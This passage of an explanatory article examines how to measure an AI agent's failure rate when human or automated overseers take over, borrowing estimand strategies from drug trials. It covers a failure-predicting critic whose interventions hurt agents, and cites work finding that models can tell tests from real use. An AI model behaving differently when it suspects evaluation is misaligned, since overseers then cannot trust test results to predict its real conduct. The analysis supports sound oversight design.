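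Vasudev and colleagues tested interventions by a critic, a small AI model that they had trained to predict failure. Given a step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the step from the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure with enough confidence, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to reconsider. The researchers tried four variants, and the table shows success rates without the critic and with the best variant.

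| Agent | HotPotQA (questions) | GAIA (assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (simulated housework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The critic helped only slightly, and only in the housework tasks, where the agents nearly always failed. MiniMax-M2.1 lost more than 25 points on HotPotQA even with the best variant. In every spoiled run on that benchmark, the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. In one case, an agent immediately identified which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic objected, the agent started searching, the critic objected to the search, and the agent ran out of steps without giving an answer.

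In one comparison using Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the success rate was 51% with the critic at its usual setting and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random steps. Better predictions would not have helped much, since success would have risen by only 4 to 8 points even if the critic had stepped in only on runs that were going to fail.

This is partly because the critic never told the agent what was wrong. A clerk who corrects an account number supplies the right answer, so r should be much higher for the clerk. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) finds a similar limit, in that feedback mainly repairs failures that leave a visible signal. These results therefore raise more concern about automatic alarms than about human overseers.

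Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks to estimate p, r and d before a company turns an intervention on. Their own pilot, on housework tasks, put p at 89% and p* at 82%, and the full test then showed a gain of 2.8 points (p-value 0.014). This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the agent succeeded in only about 11% of the pilot tasks, so the estimate that the critic spoils 56% of good runs came from a handful of tasks. A pilot that shows harm is easier to trust when the harm is as large as it was for MiniMax.

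The pilot compares one run without intervention to one run with it, so r and d also include changes due to luck. Suppose an intervention does nothing, and the agent fails in 40 of 100 tasks. By luck alone, perhaps 12 of the 40 failures succeed the second time and 12 of the 60 successes fail. The pilot then gives r = 30% and d = 20%, so p* is 40%, the same as the agent's failure rate. Luck doesn't bias the net change, which is still zero, but it makes r and d poor guides to any other set of tasks. A second run without intervention would show how much of each is due to luck.

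### Machines as overseers, and people who can't be rewound

In nearly all of these experiments, both the agent and the overseer were AI models in a simulation. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) used a fixed rule to imitate a human supervisor, and people who judged the same cases blind agreed with it closely. But the agent had only three items to choose from, and the rule was given the right answer. A human supervisor doesn't have the answer, gets tired, and comes to trust the agent. The experiments show how to measure the effect of a takeover, but the effect sizes they found don't apply to human overseers.

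A developer replaying a run can restore a database, but can't make a customer unread an email. A language model can play the customer, as in Sawarni and colleagues' work, but the result then depends on how closely the model behaves like a real customer, much as Waymo's simulations depended on a model of other drivers. Even small contacts with the outside world can make a replay differ from the original run. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered the first time. Runs with no outside contact can also be hard to restore. Shen and colleagues gave their agents no network access, but could restore only 70 of 94 runs exactly, because the others printed values that changed from one run to the next. They dropped the other 24. If the runs that a developer can't restore are also riskier, leaving them out makes the agent look safer than it is.

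Replaying a run can show what the program would have done, but not how reliably a human overseer would catch the same error again, because the overseer remembers it. A clerk who has caught a false invoice, for example, will recognise it the second time.

The agent may also behave differently if it suspects a test, and if it behaves better, the hypothetical rate will be too low. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. A model can recognise a test without acting on it, but *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that if models do act on it, test results may no longer predict behaviour in use.

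Replaying real takeovers should reduce this problem, because everything the agent saw before the takeover really happened. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes several methods that replay real usage and come close to the realism of genuine conversations. But if the agent was told in the replayed history that a clerk would check its work, the replay estimates how it performs when it expects a check. It may be more or less careful once the clerk is gone.

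### Withholding a rescue

Blocking takeovers at random harms nobody in a simulation, but in real work the resulting failures harm someone. If the firm flipped a coin to decide whether the clerk could act on each of the 300 takeovers, it would block about 150, and the program would fail in about 30 of those. The firm would make about 27 more wrong payments than usual to learn the program's failure rate.

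Medical researchers usually justify randomising patients by equipoise, or uncertainty about which treatment is better. An overseer who sees a car heading for a cyclist has no such uncertainty, and the cyclist never agreed to take part in a trial. The diabetes trial *PIONEER 1* offered rescue medication to patients above a set blood-sugar limit instead of leaving it to chance. By the same principle, interventions should not be randomised when the overseer has good reason to expect serious harm.

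Unfortunately, those takeovers affect the hypothetical rate most. In the earlier table, 40 of the 300 takeovers account for 36 of the 60 expected failures. But when an overseer is nearly certain, an experiment adds little information. The firm could let the clerk stop those 40 payments every time, count them all as failures, and flip a coin only for the other 260. The estimate would average 0.74% instead of 0.70%, and about 12 payments would go wrong in the unprotected half instead of 30. The firm could reduce its losses further by including only small payments that it can easily recover.

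Adding reviews at random is easier to defend than removing them, because nobody loses any protection. If the clerk normally looks at only some payments, the firm can randomly pick others for an extra check. These checks find failures the clerk would otherwise miss, but they provide no information about the payments the clerk always stops.

Sometimes the firm can let the AI fail without causing harm. It can let the program finish a payment the clerk wanted to stop, then hold the money until someone has compared the payment with the invoice. The firm learns whether the program was right, and the supplier waits a day at most. This works for payments, draft prescriptions and code that hasn't gone live, because there is time to catch an error before it does harm. When a car turns in front of a truck, there isn't time, so the safety driver has to brake, and the outcome without the takeover remains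 an estimate.

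## Choosing and reporting a measure

Replays, expert reviews and experiments all cost money, so a firm should check whether its decision depends on the hypothetical rate before it pays for an estimate. Often the decision doesn't depend on it. For example, a firm that intends to keep its clerk can just count wrong payments.

Researchers planning a drug trial face the same choice when patients may need rescue medication. *Defining estimands in anaesthesia clinical trials* (Siriwardena, Luu and colleagues, 2026) recommends the treatment policy strategy if doctors will routinely give the rescue drug, the hypothetical strategy if they realistically won't, and the composite strategy if needing the drug is itself a failure that matters to patients. The table applies the same reasoning to takeovers.

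| Decision | Main rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present oversight | Treatment policy | People will get the service with the overseer in place |
| Reduce or remove oversight | Hypothetical | Failures that the overseer now prevents will start to do harm |
| Plan staffing | Composite | Every takeover and every harm takes up somebody's time |
| Decide when to open an inquiry | Composite | Takeovers are more common than harm, so a sudden change shows sooner |

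### Keeping, reducing or removing oversight

A firm that keeps human oversight in place can rely on the treatment-policy rate only if the test used ordinary oversight. A rate of 0.15% measured with the best clerk on half the usual workload is a poor forecast of the rate for the rest of the office.

A firm that wants to reduce oversight without ending it has to compare two levels of oversight. The loss from cutting back is the present policy's gain over no review, as *Knowing When to Intervene* defines it, minus the reduced policy's gain. The present policy raises the success rate by 0.55 percentage points. If a clerk who read only payments to new accounts would raise it by 0.50 (an invented figure), the change would cause 5 more wrong payments in 10,000.

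Averages can mislead a firm about which reviews to cut. When the customer-service agent in *Knowing When to Intervene* ran on the model Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing its information look-ups had an average effect on the success rate close to zero, but reviewing its look-ups of account details raised the rate. A manager who saw only the average might have stopped all of these reviews. The account-details result is one of many subgroup results, so a firm should test it again before relying on it.

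A company needs the hypothetical rate before it removes all its overseers, because use of the AI can grow faster than evidence of harm. Tesla's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without monitors by late July 2026 and more than a million by September 3, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. If the company's forecast was too optimistic, many passengers will have taken the risk before enough crashes occur to show the mistake.

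### Planning staff and triggering inquiries

The composite rate is suited to planning staffing because a manager has to budget staff time for every takeover, necessary or not, and for cleaning up after every uncaught failure.

The composite also makes a sensitive alarm. Suppose the firm handles 1,000 payments a week. In a normal week, about 31 of them involve a takeover or harm, and one or two end in harm. If the firm opens an inquiry whenever the composite count reaches 48, chance alone will trigger one about every seven years. If the composite rate doubles, the count will reach 48 in about 97% of weeks. An alarm set at six harms a week would go off by chance about every four years, and it would detect a doubling of harm in only about 8% of weeks. These figures assume that takeovers and harms occur independently.

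But the composite alarm detects a surge in takeovers, which may not mean a surge in errors. If the program's errors doubled while unnecessary takeovers stayed the same, the weekly count would average 38 and reach 48 in only about 7% of weeks. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the AI is performing worse. Managers should also avoid making the rate a target, since overseers can lower it by taking over less often.

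### Two systems that change places

The choice of rate can change which of two products looks safer. System A is the program in the running example. Suppose another firm tries a rival program, System B, on 10,000 similar payments with its own clerk.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 300 | 80 |
| Rescues | 56 | 40 |
| Takeovers followed by harm | 5 | 0 |
| Missed failures | 10 | 25 |
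| Treatment-policy rate | **0.15%** | 0.25% |
| Hypothetical rate | 0.70% | **0.65%** |
| Composite rate | 3.10% | **1.05%** |

A is better on the treatment-policy rate, and B is better on the other two. B would fail slightly less often than A if left alone, but its clerk rescues only 40 of its 65 would-be failures (62%), while A's clerk rescues 56 of 70 (80%). If A's clerk supervised B and still rescued 80% of failures and caused one harm, 14 of B's payments would go wrong, compared with 15 of A's now. If B's clerk supervised A and still rescued 62%, about 27 of A's payments would go wrong, compared with 25 of B's now.

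B looks better on the composite rate mainly because A's clerk made 240 unnecessary takeovers and B's made 40. Without these takeovers, the composite counts fall to 70 and 65, the same as the hypothetical counts.

But swapping the clerks might not change the rescue rates. B's errors may be harder to spot, for instance because B sends money to a plausible wrong account while A leaves the account number blank. In that case the lower rescue rate is a defect of B, and a buyer who keeps a clerk should count it against B. To find out whether the clerks or the programs cause the difference, a firm could give the same clerks a random mixture of payments from both programs.

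If A's lower harm rate would carry over to the buyer's own office, choosing A would mean 10 fewer wrong payments and 220 more takeovers per 10,000 tasks. At 20 minutes per takeover, that is about 73 more hours of work, so A is worth choosing if a wrong payment costs the firm more than about seven hours of a clerk's wages. A buyer who plans to stop the clerk's corrections would prefer B, though B would produce only 5 fewer wrong payments per 10,000 tasks.

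That small advantage is also very uncertain. With 10,000 tasks per system, only the composite difference is clearly larger than chance would produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting the other differences, a buyer would need about 31,000 tasks per system for the treatment-policy rate and about 420,000 for the hypothetical rate. The hypothetical ranking also depends on an estimate of how many interrupted tasks would have failed without intervention. If that number were 54 of A's 300 interrupted tasks instead of 60, A would have the lower hypothetical rate. The logs alone don't determine the ranking, because they are consistent with a hypothetical rate anywhere from 0.10% to 3.10% for A and from 0.25% to 1.05% for B.

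### Different rules for different takeovers

So far, each rate has treated all takeovers alike. But the FDA guidance lets drug trials use a different strategy for each kind of intercurrent event within one estimand. Kahan and colleagues illustrate this with FLO-ELA, a trial of two ways of giving fluids during emergency bowel surgery. Some operations were likely to be cancelled after patients joined the trial, and neither method could help a patient who had no operation. The estimand therefore covers only patients who would have surgery whichever method they were assigned (a principal stratum). For cases where doctors didn't follow the assigned method, it uses a treatment policy strategy, because that happens in ordinary hospitals too.

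Sometimes the reason for an event determines the strategy. In *Defining Estimands Using a Mix of Strategies to Handle Intercurrent Events*, Qu, Shurzinske and Sethuraman (2020) sorted events, such as stopping a drug, by whether the cause was a safety problem, a lack of effect or an administrative matter. They counted patients with safety problems as getting no benefit from the new drug. For everyone else, they estimated what the result would have been if the patient had completed the treatment. In a trial comparing two insulins in 1,114 patients, the new insulin's advantage in HbA1c was 0.17 percentage points with this mixture, 0.22 with a hypothetical strategy for every event and 0.13 with treatment policy for every event. All three worked for the drug company Eli Lilly, and their mixture gave a more favorable result than treatment policy. Their reasoning is still sound, because a patient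 who can't tolerate a drug won't get its full benefit.

Some records gave only "subject's decision" as the reason for stopping, so Qu and colleagues went back to the blood-sugar and side-effect data to sort those events. An AI firm would do better to have overseers record the reason for each takeover when it happens.

Many takeovers have little to do with safety. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's research on its coding agent, attributes 7% of interruptions to users wanting to do the next step themselves and 5% to users changing their requirements. It would be odd to count a change in requirements as the agent's failure.

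Suppose the clerk's 300 takeovers divide as follows, and all 60 would-be failures are among the safety takeovers. The rules in the table suit a firm considering ending the clerk's corrections.

| Reason for the takeover | Number | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: the clerk thinks the payment is wrong | 240 | Hypothetical: estimate the result if the program had finished |
| Convenience: the clerk finds it quicker to finish by hand | 35 | Hypothetical: estimate the result if the program had finished |
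| Change of mind: a manager cancels the order | 15 | Principal stratum: leave the payment out of the population |
| Shift change: one clerk pauses the program and the next restarts it | 10 | Treatment policy: count the final result |

The same rule applies whether a clerk steps in for safety or for convenience, but the two need different evidence. Similar payments that weren't interrupted are a fair guide to what would have happened only when the clerk's reason for stepping in had nothing to do with how the payment looked. Some cases fall between safety and convenience, such as when the program is stuck and the clerk finishes by hand because it's quicker.

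If a manager would have cancelled an order regardless of what the program did, there is no payment to get right or wrong. But if the manager cancels because the program's draft looks strange, the firm should count the cancellation as a safety takeover.

Shift changes would continue without the clerk's corrections, so the firm should count whatever happens after them.

With these rules, the hypothetical rate is still 0.70% (70 out of 9,985). The composite rate falls from 3.10% to 2.50% (250 out of 9,985) if it counts only safety takeovers.

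Strategies are hard to combine when one kind of event affects another. Olarte Parra and colleagues explain that, for diabetes trials, European regulators recommend the hypothetical strategy for rescue medication and the treatment policy strategy for patients who stop the assigned drug. But some patients may stay on the drug only because rescue medication has controlled their blood sugar, so they would have stopped in the scenario without rescue. The alternative is to withhold rescue medication while patients stop or continue the drug as if they had received it, but Olarte Parra and colleagues point out that researchers couldn't run such a trial.

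The payments program has a version of this problem. If the clerk stops a payment at 4:50 p.m., that task includes no shift change. Without the safety takeover, the program might still have been working at 5:00, when the next clerk arrives, so the hypothetical rate should include the effect of that handover.

### An estimand written out in full

In *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, Hernán and colleagues criticize the ICH guideline for having researchers list intercurrent events before describing the treatment strategy in detail. They would describe the strategy first, because researchers can't tell what counts as a departure from it until it is written down. This is also good advice for measuring AI failure rates, where the strategy includes the oversight arrangement.

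The FDA guidance describes a similar simplification. If researchers define the treatment as a new drug plus a background drug "dosed as required", they need no separate rule for changes in the background dose, because those changes are part of the treatment. Likewise, if a firm defines the treatment as the program plus a clerk who corrects payments as needed, it needs no separate rule for corrections, and the result is the treatment-policy rate.

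The estimand below is for a different decision, with invented details. The firm wants to know whether it can stop having the clerk make corrections but keep the clerk available to answer the program's questions.

| Part of the estimand | Specification |
|---|---|
| Population | All supplier invoices in an ordinary quarter, except orders that a manager would cancel whatever the program did |
| AI version | Version 4.2 of the payments program, with its current settings and access to the bank |
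| Oversight arrangement | One clerk per shift, who answers the program's questions but doesn't correct, stop or replace it, apart from a pause at shift changes |
| Outcome | Harm: a payment of the wrong amount, to the wrong account or made twice, which someone discovers within 90 days |
| Safety and convenience takeovers | Hypothetical: the clerk sees the payment but lets the program finish |
| Shift changes | Treatment policy: the result counts, whichever clerk is on duty |
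| Summary measure | The percentage of payments that end in harm, with a 95% confidence interval |

The estimand is the percentage of supplier payments that version 4.2 would get wrong in an ordinary quarter if a clerk answered its questions but never corrected its work. The firm should also decide in advance what percentage it would accept. Otherwise, a manager who sees a result of 0.70% can easily decide that it is good enough.

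### The counts a report needs

A reader with a different decision to make may need another rate. The FDA guidance asks trial reports to give the number and timing of each kind of intercurrent event. For an AI system, the report should give these counts:

- tasks started, and how many of them the user cancelled
- tasks with at least one takeover, by reason, and when the takeovers happened
- tasks with a takeover that ended in harm
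- tasks without a takeover that ended in harm
- tasks whose outcome nobody has established
- takeovers that someone later checked by replay or expert review, how the firm selected them, and in how many the AI would have failed

The second count is of tasks, not takeovers, because a programmer may interrupt an agent five times in a single task. For all takeovers together, let N be the number of tasks, K the tasks with a takeover, H₁ the harms in those tasks, and H₀ the harms in the other tasks. Then:

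treatment-policy rate = (H₁ + H₀) ÷ N

composite rate = (K + H₀) ÷ N

The hypothetical rate lies between H₀ ÷ N and the composite rate, provided the AI would behave the same way without the overseer. If the later checks suggest that the AI would have failed in a share q of the interrupted tasks, the estimate is (H₀ + K × q) ÷ N.

If a report published only System A's treatment-policy rate of 0.15%, readers could not work out any of the other rates. That rate would also be uncertain if nobody had established what happened to another 20 payments. Harm could then have occurred in 15 to 35 tasks, and the treatment-policy rate could be as high as 0.35%.

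The report should also make clear that 0.15% and 0.70% aren't the ends of a margin of error. Kahan and colleagues say that a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a result depends on its assumptions, must keep the same estimand. For System A's hypothetical rate, the firm could vary q, which would give a rate of 0.55% if q were 15% and 0.85% if q were 25%.

### How well drug trials do this

Medicine's experience suggests that publishing a framework doesn't make people use it properly. Clark, Wicentowski and colleagues (2025), in *Are estimands being correctly used?*, searched 29,212 research applications submitted in the UK from 2011 to 2020 and found 81 that tried to define at least part of a main estimand. Of the 15 that used a hypothetical strategy for patients who didn't keep to their treatment, 11 did not explain how the imagined scenario would come about. Neither did any of the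 five that used the strategy for rescue medication. An AI report would make the same mistake if it gave a failure rate "without human intervention" but didn't specify whether anyone was there to answer questions.

Of the 81 protocols, 35 defined the population as the patients the statisticians would analyze, rather than the patients the question concerned. The AI equivalent is to define the population as "all tasks completed without a takeover", which removes most of the tasks the AI would have failed. Clark and colleagues found that the share of correct definitions improved little after the ICH guideline came out, though their data end only a year later.

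Siriwardena and colleagues reviewed 139 anaesthesia trials published in leading journals between January 2020 and June 2024. None stated its main estimand. The reviewers could work it out in 19% of the trials but not in 75%, and 6% were unclear. They could identify the main outcome in every trial, but in 60% they couldn't tell how the researchers had dealt with intercurrent events, mostly because the researchers had excluded patients without explaining why the remaining group answered their question. Defining harm clearly is therefore not enough to make a failure rate interpretable.

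### Whether several rates do more harm than good

One objection to publishing several rates is that they will confuse readers. Hindley, Hartley and colleagues (2026), in *Tools to help patients and other stakeholders’ input*, acknowledge that even people with a statistical background can find the strategies hard to understand. They produced a video, an infographic and an editable slide to help researchers discuss the options with patients, but haven't yet tested these in real trials. They also offer no method for settling disagreements, such as when patients prefer one strategy and doctors another.

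When there are several rates, companies can also choose which one to advertise. System A's seller could truthfully say that only 0.15% of payments go wrong, and System B's seller could truthfully say that B has about a third as many takeovers and failures as A. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats this kind of freedom as a threat to a study's conclusions if researchers haven't committed to their choices beforehand.

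Drug regulators address this by having researchers fix the main estimand in advance. Under the FDA guidance, the trial protocol names one primary estimand and the main method of estimating it. In the final report, the researchers state which analyses they planned, which they added before they knew who had received which treatment, and which they added afterwards. An AI firm can similarly write down which failure rate will be its main measure before anyone looks at the results. If its staff have already studied last quarter's log, they can commit to a measure for next quarter.

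This deals with the confusion reasonably well, because most readers need only the main rate and the decision it is meant to inform. A salesperson can still quote a more flattering rate, but a company that published only one rate could also choose the flattering one, and readers would have nothing to compare it with. A large buyer can also specify the estimand in its call for bids, so that the sellers of A and B have to report the same main rate and the counts behind it.
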